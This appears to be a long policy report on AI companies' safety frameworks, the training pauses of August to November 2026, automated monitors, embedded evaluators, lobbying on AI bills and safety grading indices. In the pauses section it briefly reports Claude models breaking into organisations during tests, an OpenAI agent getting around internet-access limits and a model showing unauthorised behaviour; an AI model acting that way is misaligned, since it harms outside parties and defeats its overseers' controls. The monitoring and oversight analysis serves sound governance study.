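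Some defenders of frameworks never expected them to bind a company determined to go ahead. They hoped that companies would try out tests and safeguards that lawmakers could later make compulsory, which is easier when several companies already use them. This goal is reasonable and, judging by California's law, seems to have been partly achieved. However, a framework can serve it without being called a commitment to pause.

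### How well companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half.

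The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the relevant protections, though the company may still have them, and companies have the best excuse for saying little when the subject is security. The scores are a better guide to whether outsiders can check the promises than to whether companies kept them. The lack of evidence is still a serious failing for a public promise, because a company could describe the kinds of protection it uses without helping a thief much.

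The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, and METR, a nonprofit, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised an updated version within three months, but took about six.

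Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best part of every framework would have reached only 52%. Numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development, which would let an outsider tell that a company had broken the Seoul promise, were among the weakest areas. Low scores in the second year may be excusable, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their standards. But the companies chose to promise thresholds in 2024, when they presumably knew how hard it would be to set them.

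Anthropic has since moved many of its promises into its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results between April and September.

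This goal is concrete and Anthropic met it early. Most of the companies' promises can't be judged this clearly. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. The goal covered safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used the safeguards for biological weapons. If Anthropic had missed the date, it would have had to explain why, but a roadmap goal, unlike a pause commitment, wouldn't have required it to stop anything.

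### The pauses of August to November 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed more work on safety grounds than they had visibly stopped under their frameworks in the previous three years.

| Announced | What stopped | Stated reason | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Independent reports on the attack |
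| 31 August, Anthropic | Its riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking ability, for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Anthropic's own account |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around limits on internet access | OpenAI's own account |
| 28 September, OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on safety tests and unauthorised behaviour | That the model did not come out |
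| 30 November, Anthropic | Early training of its next model, from November to January, and general release of new advanced models | Time to improve staffing, security and alignment | Whether new models come out |

Judging by these reasons, no company paused training because a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold in its framework. The closest case is OpenAI's handling of Astra in early August. The later pauses in training followed accidents. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the November delay a proactive step, so it followed neither a test result nor an accident. Frameworks are designed for a company that discovers a danger by testing and then decides what to do, but in 2026 the companies mostly discovered the danger when their models attacked someone. The frameworks may still have helped in less visible ways, for example by giving staff a procedure to follow.

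Anthropic's August measures covered staff as well as models. Product teams stopped building new features, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. This is a good way to design a pause, because work resumes when the problem is fixed. A pause with an end date is easier for outsiders to follow, but it can expire before the problem is fixed. Anthropic's six-week delay is mostly a pause of this kind, although KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* describes it as "at least" six weeks. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, but only OpenAI can check whether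 that condition is met.

By early December OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model. Cancelling GPT-6.1 had therefore delayed OpenAI's next flagship by about ten weeks at most. A short delay is still what a good safety process should produce if the newer model behaves better. But it is much less than the open-ended halt that the early frameworks described.

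The pauses are also relevant to the argument that caution ruins a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after it had sold shares to the public, and that its share price rose on the news. Amodei calls the delays costly, and they probably are, since the company has fewer new products to sell. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. A company that claims it can't afford to pause now has to explain why a longer delay would be so different.

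### Automatic stops and a 14-day wait

OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's version blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These pauses have a clear trigger and don't require an executive to choose between safety and a launch date. However, they stop only one task or run rather than a whole project, and they work only if the monitor detects the danger.

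On 30 November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to do research on future models. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If a generation of models takes $T$ days to develop and every generation has to wait $w$ days before it can work on its successor, the number of generations in a year is at most

$$\frac{365}{T+w}$$

A 14-day wait reduces the number of generations a year from about 4.1 to 3.5 when $T$ is 90 days, and from 26 to 13 when $T$ is 14 days. The wait therefore has little effect at today's speeds but a larger one as development gets faster. However fast research becomes, the wait allows no more than 26 generations a year, which is still an extremely high limit. The calculation also overstates the effect, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

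How Anthropic uses the 14-day wait matters more than its length. Staff could, for example, look for signs that the new model would sabotage the research, and extend the wait if they found any. Outsiders cannot tell from published models whether Anthropic keeps this promise, because the promise concerns models that only its staff and agents use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. They are independent experts who work inside a company over a long period, with much the same access as its employees, instead of testing a finished model for a few days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting them. The evaluators could enter the offices, use internal systems, read risk assessments and investigate incidents. They could publish their findings without the company's approval, within some limits for confidentiality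 and security. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could check things that outsiders can't see. She could use computing records to check whether a paused training run had stopped, or whether staff had started using a new model on the tenth day instead of the fourteenth. She could also report cases in which a model came close to a threshold and managers decided it had not reached it.

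Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. thezvi welcomes this but says that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. This was predictable, and some limits are sensible, since an evaluator with full access is also a security risk. But the company sets those limits, and evaluators can't report on systems they don't know about.

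Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. If the remaining staff conclude that speaking candidly is dangerous, an evaluator working inside the company with access to its systems may learn less than METR did from outside. Evaluators also can't stop a launch, although they can publish a warning.

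### When the promise becomes law

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The European Commission gained powers to enforce this duty a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Restricting or withdrawing a model is the nearest a government can come to imposing a pause, although this power covers only the European market and not what companies do with unreleased models elsewhere. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the law still applies to both.

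California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. The European penalty of 3% would be about $1 billion on that revenue, which makes it a much stronger deterrent unless California finds a great many violations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

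SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises, as those who saw frameworks as a trial run for regulation had hoped. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". There is also an innocent explanation, since lawyers like precise duties and a public policy can be more ambitious. But as a result, California may not be able to enforce the promises that Anthropic advertises most.

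The federal government has relied on pressure so far. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

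The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, and announce a process to ensure that its models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

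Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to judge the quality of the audit. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract again next year, and the auditor has to be in place a month before the standards are due. Accountants have a similar conflict of interest, but they work with detailed rules and can lose their licences. None of the December milestones sets a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

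In November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls sweeping. Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release and would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, American officials already have some say over launches, but without published criteria that would let anyone predict or challenge a decision.

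They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and public release, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. Testing before internal use would cover the unreleased models behind the worst accidents of 2026. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later.

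## What the organisations ask of governments

The companies these bills would apply to also try to shape them. Policy engagement is anything an organisation does to influence the rules governments make. Outsiders can look for it in published proposals, testimony, positions on specific bills, lobbying and political donations.

A proposal commits a company to little, because no legislature has to adopt it and the company can leave out the awkward details. Testimony is public, but executives can contradict it later. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models, and in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Supporting a bill is better evidence of what a company wants, since the bill might bind it within months. Lobbying may matter more than any of these, but outsiders see only part of it. American companies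 must report what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took.

### Requests from six companies

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on the most capable systems. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company wants testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. It also wants "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These could be the most demanding item, but they would require someone with the power to block deployment, and OpenAI named no federal bill that would create such gates.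 Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that Congress would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the evaluators' authority.

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposals in the Advanced AI Framework in June, and said it was more confident about some parts than others. Its chief executive, Amodei, was impatient for action, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

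Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his five proposals for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Companies would have to host embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
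- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period is the easiest of these to quantify. If a generation of models takes 90 days to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of generations a year from about 4.1 to between 2.0 and 2.4. However fast research became, the wait would limit a company to four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, still thinks the proposed waits would let progress accelerate dramatically from today's pace. He may be right, since companies could keep using the previous model during the wait.

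In its own framework in June, Google called for government-overseen audits of frontier models, Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, judges Amodei's proposals more detailed and explicit than those of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI.

xAI's position is hard to pin down. Elon Musk supported a demanding California safety bill in 2024 and agreed with Amodei's September call for a slower pace. But at the end of 2025 xAI sued to block a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Meta and Mistral have mostly asked for fewer rules. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, arguing that it went beyond the law, and has campaigned for freedom to release open models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU to delay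 important parts of its AI Act by two years.

The companies that ask for safety rules also ask for help to build AI faster. In their March 2025 submissions on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI and Google asked the government to override state AI laws and protect their use of copyrighted text for training. Anthropic asked for government testing of models and for 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027.

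In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for governments to be able to slow, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI. The letter is good evidence that some staff worry about the pace, but its signatories couldn't commit their employers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but were less sure how dangerous it would be. They were also unsure that pacing would do more good than harm. They recommended that governments prepare now by defining danger thresholds. If a company crossed one, officials would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

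### Conduct on three bills

California's SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European ones. Technology trade groups opposed SB 53. Anthropic's support was useful to the bill's sponsor, but the bill would require little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework.

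OpenAI endorsed SB 813, a California auditing bill, on 9 September 2026, the same day Governor Newsom signed it. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, but Diario TI notes that it doesn't itself oblige developers to hire them. OpenAI backed three other California bills at the same time, and said it had changed its mind about some of the four because of the recent jump in capabilities. Changing its mind on new evidence is to OpenAI's credit. Its support could still have helped the two bills that Newsom had not yet signed, but it came too late to affect the legislature's votes or the text of the bills.

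The main federal test is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fist and colleagues add that developers would have to send the department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

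In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page draft supported by two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Critics including the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected that the draft would override state laws on AI development. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted officials to have powers they could use before a catastrophe was imminent.

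Representative Sam Liccardo said that the biggest developers and safety advocates agree on disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But OpenAI's September request did not mention the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House for seven weeks. Anthropic circulated its own bill.

### What Anthropic's lobbyists circulated

The draft became public on 16 October. Gold reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that it put Anthropic on the defensive. The table compares the draft with Amodei's November essay and the FRONTIER Act.

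| | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's essay | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When could the government stop a model? | When it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When it is judged unsafe | When the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government | The commerce secretary |
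| What happens to state rules? | Federal law overrides those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas | National standards replace a patchwork of state rules |

The draft also required the danger to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other federal agency could have acted alone to halt a model's development, release or internal use.

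That would have removed a power the government was already using. In June, Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Later that month the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, an arrangement Altman called "not our preferred long term model". Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since the same administration had blacklisted it in February over its limits on military use. But a court hearing takes time, and the threshold is high. The attack on Hugging Face did little tangible damage, so to stop the models behind it, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the next attack could be far worse.

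Anthropic's position on state law also changed. In June it argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Anthropic could say that its draft met this condition, because the draft borrowed language from SB 53 and added independent evaluation. But the draft would also have stopped states from later passing stricter rules on the same subjects. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as thezvi quotes him. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm caused by their carelessness.

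### Money for politicians and lobbyists

Leading the Future, an American political committee, wants a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. It is a super PAC, which means it can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave it $25 million that year.

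On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, mainly to influence state elections.

Brockman's donation was personal, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI's policy is, but it fits badly with the company's September statement that it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. Leading the Future also campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost a primary election in June 2026. Several candidates ran, and one defeat doesn't show that the money decided the result. Other legislators will still have noticed that the sponsor of an AI safety bill faced this opposition and lost.

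Lobbying budgets were much smaller than these donations, at least in 2024. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying that year, OpenAI less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. Meta's total covers every issue it lobbied on, including privacy and children's safety, so it is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI.

### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

Economists speak of regulatory capture when a regulated industry gains control of its regulator or its rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan invites this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules aimed at laboratories with armies of lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". The argument has four steps:

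1. The largest developers have the most influence over the rules.
2. Rules cost small companies more in relation to their size.
3. Rules therefore keep rivals out and make the largest developers richer.
4. The largest developers ask for rules for this reason.

The organisations' influence on governments is well documented. Anthropic wrote an entire bill, and large developers can also hire people who know how governments work. For example, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI in June 2026 as its head of strategic futures.

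The claim about costs depends on which companies a law covers. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be twice the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.02% for Anthropic at its 2026 revenue rate. But most current proposals exempt start-ups that small. Anthropic's framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on small companies that aren't working at the frontier.

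The definition of a large developer matters a great deal to Safe Superintelligence, which has billions in funding but nothing on sale. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act defined large developers by revenue, so it would have excluded the company. Anthropic's spending test could include it. Including it seems right for safety, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has any customers, but Anthropic's test would also reach a potential rival sooner.

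It is less clear that the rules would keep rivals out. A waiting period slows the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up, but if it binds every leading company equally, it also helps preserve their order. Amodei's suggestion of a limited exemption from competition law deserves more suspicion, because companies allowed to agree to slow down together could use the same meetings to protect their profits. He also supports three bills aimed at restricting China's access to advanced chips. These bills would directly hold back Chinese rivals, whether or not the restrictions improved safety.

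In September, President Trump questioned the companies' motives by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies do sometimes ask for strict rules that suit them. Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that restricted tobacco advertising. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because it would make Philip Morris's lead harder to challenge, but it also gave health officials power over tobacco for the first time. A company's selfish motive is a reason to read its proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail to protect the public.

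Capture could also happen without harming small rivals. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator who approves models one at a time will approve some dangerous ones. This objection is more serious than Le Pogam's because exempting start-ups doesn't answer it. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their own auditors, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Fathom's preferred solution is for the government to revoke the licence of any auditor whose work proves unreliable, but officials might discover the problem only after an accident.

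### Praise in general, resistance in particular

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI accuses Anthropic of saying sensible things about regulation while lobbying against it. The charge is true only if the company asks for strong rules in general but opposes or weakens bills that would impose them. Its objections to those bills must also be excuses, since a supporter of regulation can honestly oppose a badly written law.

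Bullock is right that Anthropic's October draft of a federal bill gave the government much weaker powers than Amodei's essay recommended only six weeks later, and Anthropic's lobbyists had been asking Congress for the weaker version. But he overstates the case when he argues that the draft, which he says is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, attempted nothing the essay describes. The draft required testing and independent evaluation, which are also in the essay. In October, Bullock himself called it "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also claims that all of Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company seeking as little oversight as possible, but its support for SB 53 counts against this.

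The charge fits OpenAI's earlier conduct better. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. That is reasonable, since a company can't easily build a different model for each state. In September 2026 a federal bill with licensed evaluators and a power to suspend development was available, but OpenAI asked for federal rules without endorsing it. The company may have had objections to the text, but it named neither the bill nor its objections, so legislators couldn't tell what it wanted changed.

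Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five proposals one of his top priorities. In response, Bullock suggested that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then publicly support or oppose it.

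## Grading companies on safety

Customers and officials who want to know whether Anthropic takes safety more seriously than Mistral are unlikely to read both companies' frameworks, papers and lobbying records. Several groups now review this kind of evidence and combine it into a single published mark, called a composite grade, for each company. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

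### Turning evidence into a mark

A rater chooses indicators, gathers evidence about each company, scores it, decides how much each indicator should count and combines the results. If company $c$ scores $x_{ci}$ on indicator $i$, and the rater gives that indicator the weight $w_i$, the usual composite is a weighted average:

$$G_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ci}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, works this way. The table shows how Anthropic got its score of 27% in July 2025.

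| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against their developers) | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

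Research carried only 14% of the weight but supplied over a third of Anthropic's points, because the company did well there and badly almost everywhere else. Equal weights would have hardly changed the overall scores. Anthropic would have scored 26% instead of the published 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. The choice of categories matters more than their weights, since DeepMind beat Anthropic on scheming, security and planning.

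### Where the criteria come from

Choosing indicators means deciding what a good company does. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) offers one answer, based on a survey of experts about 50 practices for AGI developers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, approached 92 experts, and 51 replied. The table shows the practices with the highest and lowest average agreement, on a scale with a maximum of 2.

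| Most agreed | Mean | Least agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other developers | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 | Let other developers scrutinise the work | 0.7 |
| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 | Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
| Attack one's own models to find weaknesses | 1.8 | Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |

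Even the least popular practice had more support than opposition, and the average agreement score across all 50 practices was 1.39. Apart from audits, the experts most strongly supported practices a company can carry out by itself. They gave less support to telling outsiders or slowing down.

The survey is a reasonable basis for choosing which indicators to grade companies on, but a poor one for deciding how much each should count. Respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on it, and the researchers asked them whether companies should adopt each practice, not how much harm it would prevent. The researchers also picked the experts, partly by availability.

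Four of the top five practices have close equivalents in the AI Safety Index, which has indicators for dangerous-capability tests, independent review and outside testing before release. But the institute doesn't list the survey in its main bibliography, so both may just have drawn on the same ideas. The institute does acknowledge other sources. The index's domains resemble those of the European Union's code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, and its indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

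### Nine companies and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. Staff chose them mainly from a public ranking of the most capable models on 11 April 2026, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek although it had dropped out of the top ten. A company that has released no models, such as Safe Superintelligence, wouldn't qualify.

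The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and journalism, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Robert Trager, Yi Zeng and Sneha Revanur. Six are academics, and Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field.

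| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− (0.88) |
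| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F (0.33) |

The leaders got their best marks for disclosing their practices. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy.

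Reviewers found gaps at every company. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, was the weakest domain. The institute states in its summary that "no company exceeds C-" there. The highest grade on the scorecard is D+, one step lower, so the statement is true, but a reader would naturally conclude that at least one company had earned a C−.

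An average lets a company offset a low grade in one domain with a high grade in another. A reader who thinks openness is no substitute for a plan to control the technology could give existential safety half the total weight. Based on the published letter grades, Anthropic's score would then be about 2.05 and OpenAI's about 1.78. Their order would stay the same, but both grades would be noticeably lower.

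### Checking Anthropic's grade

The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which a B is 3.0, a B− is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. Anthropic's six letters average

$$\frac{2.3+2.7+2.7+1.3+3.0+3.3}{6} = 2.55$$

but its published score is 2.66.

Rounding can explain this. The institute averages reviewers' grades within each domain before assigning a letter, and it seems to round down. Anthropic got a C+ with an overall score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B−. If the domain letters work the same way, a C+ can mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and Anthropic's six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Rounding to the nearest letter would also allow Anthropic's 2.66, but it would allow Meta at most 1.26, below its published score of 1.32. All nine companies score higher than the average of their letters, as expected if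 the institute rounds down.

The rounding rule affects one of the institute's main findings, that three companies failed, "one each from the US (xAI), China (DeepSeek), and Europe (Mistral)". With ordinary rounding, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D−, Anthropic would get a B−, and only Mistral would fail.

Reviewers use their discretion earlier, when they grade each domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. Suppose a company scores 4, 3 and 3 on its legal structure and two measures of its whistleblowing policy, but 1 for how it has treated whistleblowers. A reviewer who counts all four equally gets 2.75, a B−. Another who thinks the treatment of whistleblowers should count for half gets 2.17, a C. Both grades are defensible, and readers can't tell which approach a reviewer took, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

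Reviewers' discretion can also lead to companies being treated unevenly. The 2026 edition added an indicator for military use of AI, but the institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, although xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and credited it for its limits on domestic surveillance.

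### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since late 2024. The December 2025 scores come from the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | 42 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
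| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The largest rise came between the first two editions, when the institute also cut and revised its list of indicators, so it is unclear how much the companies improved. The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators, added two on current harms (military use and the handling of serious incidents) and left the panel largely unchanged.

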